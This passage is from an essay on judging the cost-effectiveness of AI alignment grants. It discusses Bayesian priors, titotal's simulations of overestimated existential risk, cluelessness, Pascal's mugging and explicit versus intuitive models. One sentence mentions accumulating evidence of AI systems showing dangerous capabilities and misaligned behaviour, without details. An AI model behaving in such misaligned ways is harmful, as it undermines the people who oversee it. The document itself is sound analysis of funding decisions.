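If the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, it raises the median only from 1 to 2.5. The mean, which matters to a funder who maximises expected value, is still 21. But most of that comes from the prior. Under the prior, a few projects are hundreds of times better than typical ones, so even a project that nobody has studied has a mean of 14.

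### The prior is also a guess

Karnofsky uses BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, to illustrate the problem. To stop a few enthusiastic reviews from putting a beer at the top, the site adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's score, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under this rule, a restaurant with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70. BeerAdvocate gives no reason for adding ten reviews instead of one or 100. Karnofsky believes it used to add more, and says the rankings changed dramatically when it changed the number.

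A prior for alignment grants is hard to set because nobody knows how much risk the average grant removes, or whether the right comparison group is alignment grants, research grants or charity in general. BeerAdvocate, by contrast, knows how people rate the average beer. GiveWell admits that a prior is hard to justify formally, but that is no reason to leave it out, because taking an estimate at face value amounts to assuming that a project a million times better than average is as likely as an ordinary one.

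The shape of the prior also matters. Suppose the typical error is a factor of ten, and a project is estimated to be a million times as good as a typical one. With the prior from the last example, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, you divide the estimate by 1,000. With a power law in which projects ten times as good are ten times as rare, you divide it by only about 200. For an estimate of a billion times, you divide by about 30,000 with the bell curve and still about 200 with the power law. A heavy-tailed prior, which gives extreme values more probability, therefore reduces very high estimates less, although it can reduce moderately high ones more.

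### Are estimates of AI risk far too high?

Most of the models multiply by the size of the risk from AI, so overestimating that risk inflates the estimated value of every alignment grant. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) simulated a researcher who estimates the chance that each of 100 threats will destroy humanity. The true chances follow the power law above, starting at one in 10 million, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 100. The threat ranked most likely usually looks about 1% likely, but its true chance is closer to one in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of 60,000 with 100 threats and about 1,000 with ten.

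A correction of this size would drastically reduce the estimated value of alignment research. If someone estimates the risk from AI at 10% and that estimate is 50,000 times too high, the true risk is two in a million. Eliminating that risk would be worth about $83 million by the standard of health charities, counting only people alive today. That is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

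Commenters objected that the result follows from the inputs. One, dan.pandori, thought titotal had made the true risks too similar and the errors too large. Another, Jack_S, pointed out that the simulation all but rules out high true risks. With titotal's settings, there is a 99.9% chance that none of the 100 threats exceeds 1%, so any estimate above that is almost certainly too high. Raising all the true risks wouldn't change the overestimate within the range titotal tested, but raising them far enough would shrink it, because nobody can overestimate a 10% risk more than tenfold.

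Jack_S also argued that several people identified AI as a danger independently, often before anyone ranked threats, and that evidence of dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour has accumulated since. The simulation doesn't model learning from evidence. titotal doubts that discussion corrects such errors, citing a forecasting tournament in which participants who disagreed about extinction risk barely converged, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The tournament result is a good reason to distrust a consensus formed through debate alone, but not to ignore what people have since observed AI systems do. The simulation provides much better support for reducing the highest estimates somewhat than for reducing them by any particular factor.

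GiveWell made a more modest correction when it cut its estimate of the benefits of treating children for worms by a factor of about eight, because the estimate relied heavily on a single trial. titotal found no similar adjustment in estimates of existential risk, which aren't based on any trials. An eightfold cut would raise the cost of the project in the general formula's worked example from $308 million to about $2.5 billion per basis point. The project would still be more cost-effective than health charities, but not by much.

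If all the estimates are equally noisy, correcting them doesn't change their order, as the commenter MaxReith noted. A funder choosing between similar alignment grants should still pick the one with the highest estimate, but expect less from it than estimated. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. In another simulation, titotal gave half the threats typical errors of a factor of ten and the other half errors of a factor of 100. The top threat in the noisier half looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat in the other, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Toby Ord rates the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. titotal doesn't conclude that Ord has the order wrong, since that depends on how much less certain the AI estimate is.

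### When nobody knows whether research helps

Lowering *q*, the chance that a project's effect is good, can turn an estimated benefit into an estimated harm, whereas shrinking the estimate towards zero only makes the benefit smaller. A funder might choose 55% for *q* and admit that 45% or 65% would have been just as reasonable. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to treating two estimates of 50% the same way when the reasoning behind one is much shakier.

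Philosophers call someone clueless about an action if that person has no good basis for saying whether it does more good than harm. One way to represent this is with imprecise probabilities, which give a range for *q* without treating any value in it as more likely than another. Such a range has no average for a funder to compare with the break-even point, as a probability distribution would.

Take a project with a 20% chance of having an effect, which removes 5 bp of risk if the effect is good. Suppose *q* could be anything from 40% to 70%:

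| Harm relative to help (*m*) | Expected reduction if *q* is 40% | Expected reduction if *q* is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 bp | 0.61 bp |
| 1 | −0.20 bp | 0.40 bp |

If *m* is 0.3, the project lowers risk at every value in the range, so the funder can go ahead without choosing a single value. If *m* is 1, the range includes the break-even point, and the decision depends on the funder's decision rule. A funder who prefers an option only when it is better at every value in the range has no preference between the grant and doing nothing. One who judges the project by its worst case rejects it. Adding a guaranteed benefit of 0.01 bp wouldn't give the first funder a reason to prefer the grant, because the range would still run from −0.19 to 0.41 bp, but it would give one to a funder who thought the two options were exactly equal in value.

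Cluelessness can also affect comparisons between alignment grants. Suppose two grants cost the same and support the same kind of technique, but one has twice the effect. That grant is better if the technique lowers risk and worse if it raises risk. A funder who doesn't know the sign of the effect can't rank the two, even though factors such as the size of the future cancel out. The funder can still rank two grants with effects of equal size if one is always more likely to help. If its *q* is ten percentage points higher than the other's, whatever the other's true value, it removes 0.2 bp more risk in expectation (with *m* at 1).

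Malaria nets also have unknown effects on the distant future, so a funder who counts those effects may be clueless about nets too. But a funder who counts only the next few decades can be confident that nets save lives, but much less confident that a given alignment grant lowers risk. Cluelessness is therefore a stronger objection to alignment research than to nets if the funder ignores the distant future.

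A funder has to decide what to do with its money however uncertain the numbers are. Rethink Priorities accepts that many allocations close to its own are probably just as defensible, and that publishing a range would be more candid. It publishes a single split because donors need specific proportions to divide a donation. That practical need is a reason to choose a split, but not evidence that the chosen split is right.

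### Is an alignment grant a Pascal's mugging?

In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can name enough victims to make paying look right in expected value. GiveWell answers with the formula for shrinking estimates. If the claimed value is *X* and its error is also about *X*, the adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so bigger threats deserve less attention. This result depends on a prior with thin tails. With the power law above and a typical error of a factor of ten, the adjusted value of a high estimate is always about a two-hundredth of the claim, so it grows with the claim.

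Some arguments for reducing existential risk have a similar form. Reflective Altruism's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, cites Nick Bostrom's argument that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives. If you count only people alive today, the same reduction saves about 83 lives in expectation. The rest of the value depends on how many people will live in the future, and Thorstad thinks such figures are too high by many orders of magnitude.

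The chance that one alignment grant prevents extinction is also tiny. At $100 million per basis point, it is one in 20 million for a $50,000 grant. But 60,000 such grants would cost $3 billion and together reduce the risk by 30 basis points, or 0.3 percentage points. That is NunoSempere's middle estimate for what the whole field has achieved so far, and about the size of the mortality risk that Americans faced from Covid-19. If funders rejected every $50,000 grant because its own chance of success was too small, they would forgo that whole reduction.

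This argument works only if the chance is small because the grant is small. Suppose instead that a research programme can help only if a particular theory of AI is correct, and that the theory has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Sixty thousand grants to that programme would still have at most a one-in-a-million chance of helping. The same limit applies when the case for funding depends on a one-in-a-million chance that the future will be astronomically large. Ordinary alignment research avoids this objection only if the field as a whole has a reasonable chance of reducing the risk, and whether it does is still a matter of judgement.

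### Estimates that nobody can check

Someone who estimates existential risk gets almost no feedback, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. If one person puts the risk this century at 1% and another puts it at 50%, humanity's survival would only about double the odds of the first estimate relative to the second, because they gave survival a 99% and a 50% chance. Survival would be even weaker evidence about whether a grant had reduced the risk by a basis point.

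Without feedback, estimates can stay far apart. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at anything from one in 100 billion to one in ten. Agreement can also mislead if people copy one another's estimates, and titotal suspects that early overestimates of AI risk spread this way through a close-knit community.

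Modellers can also choose inputs that give the result they want, perhaps without noticing. If a model multiplies five uncertain inputs and the modeller doubles each one, the result is 32 times as high, although no single input looks unreasonable. A sceptic can lower the result just as easily.

In the podcast interview *#18 David Thorstad*, Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He thinks the question is how often people searching a haystack recognise a needle and how often they mistake hay for one. Suppose one speculative danger in 1,000 is real, and researchers recognise 90% of the real ones but wrongly accept 10% of the others. Then fewer than 1% of the dangers they accept are real. When the interviewers asked what makes a claim extraordinary, he said it comes "mostly back to priors".

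The interviewers replied that effective altruists had warned about pandemics before Covid-19, and about AI before most people worried about it. Thorstad answered that the warnings were about existential catastrophes, which haven't happened, and that some of the same people had earlier predicted disaster from nanotechnology. Both points are fair, but the record can't settle how likely AI is to cause extinction, because an accurate warning about a new technology shows only that someone noticed its importance early.

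Funders can test some of the steps between a grant and a reduction in risk. NunoSempere suggests comparing people who narrowly got into a fellowship with people who narrowly missed out, to see whether the fellowship improved their later work. titotal suggests asking researchers to rank a set of risks whose true probabilities are known, to measure how much they overrate the one they rank highest. These tests could correct a model's estimates of research output and of its typical error, but not its estimate of how much risk a piece of research removes.

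### Are unstated models any better?

A funder who refuses to use a model still faces these problems. Davis writes in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that "everyone is modeling, even if they think they aren't." A grantmaker who chooses alignment over malaria nets by instinct has still made assumptions about the size of the risk, the chance of success and the value of the future. Rethink Priorities argues that such choices are opaque even to the person making them, so others can't easily challenge or improve them. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) adds that the curse also affects funders who compare opportunities informally, because they too pick the one that looks best.

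The errors in published alignment models support this argument. Outsiders could catch Hazem's mistaken figure for AI risk and the division error in the 2023 megaproject's quoted price because both modellers had written their numbers down. A grantmaker with an equally wrong number in mind might never discover the mistake. But these errors also show that publishing a model isn't enough, since people can cite a result for years without checking it.

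Rethink Priorities says that explicit models make it harder to adjust the reasoning to reach a preferred answer, because once you have set the numbers you have to accept the result. That is true of the arithmetic, but a modeller can still change the inputs after seeing the result. A commenter on *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs* complained that some quantified analyses are just intuitions with numbers attached. Putting a number on an intuition still has some use, because a grantmaker who calls success "unlikely" might mean 1% or 0.001%, and the grant is worth 1,000 times as much in the first case.

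Expert judgement has strengths that the models lack. An experienced grantmaker may know that a team misses its deadlines or that an AI company is unlikely to adopt the team's work, and gets some feedback on both. Grantmakers get no feedback on how many basis points of risk a grant removed, so experience doesn't make their estimates of that more reliable. NunoSempere recommends using expert intuition "in moderation", and doubts that funders can stop relying on it soon, because they have too little capacity to produce good estimates.

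On GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky distinguished sequence thinking, which follows one chain of assumptions to its conclusion, from cluster thinking, which combines several lines of reasoning and limits the weight of any one. He finds sequence thinking better for generating and discussing ideas, because it makes assumptions visible and allows surprising conclusions, but he trusts cluster thinking more for choosing what to do. A funder who applied this to an alignment grant would treat a very low cost per basis point as a reason to investigate further, but would not let it override serious doubts about the team or about whether the work would reduce risk or increase it.

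NunoSempere uses models more modestly, to identify organisations that are doing nothing at all or are so inefficient that a funder can reject them early. This requires much less accuracy than ranking good grants. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten and we ignore any prior, a project that seems to cost $100 million per basis point has only a 63% chance of really being cheaper than one that seems to cost $300 million. But a project that seems to cost $100 billion has about a 6% chance of really costing less than NunoSempere's ceiling of $3 billion. With typical errors of a factor of 100, the two chances are 57% and 22%.

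Sometimes a funder can reject a project without a best estimate of its cost-effectiveness. If a proposal costs $10 billion and addresses a risk that everyone puts below one basis point (0.01%), even eliminating that risk would cost more than $10 billion per basis point. This test rarely rules out alignment research, because many people put the risk from AI at hundreds or thousands of basis points.
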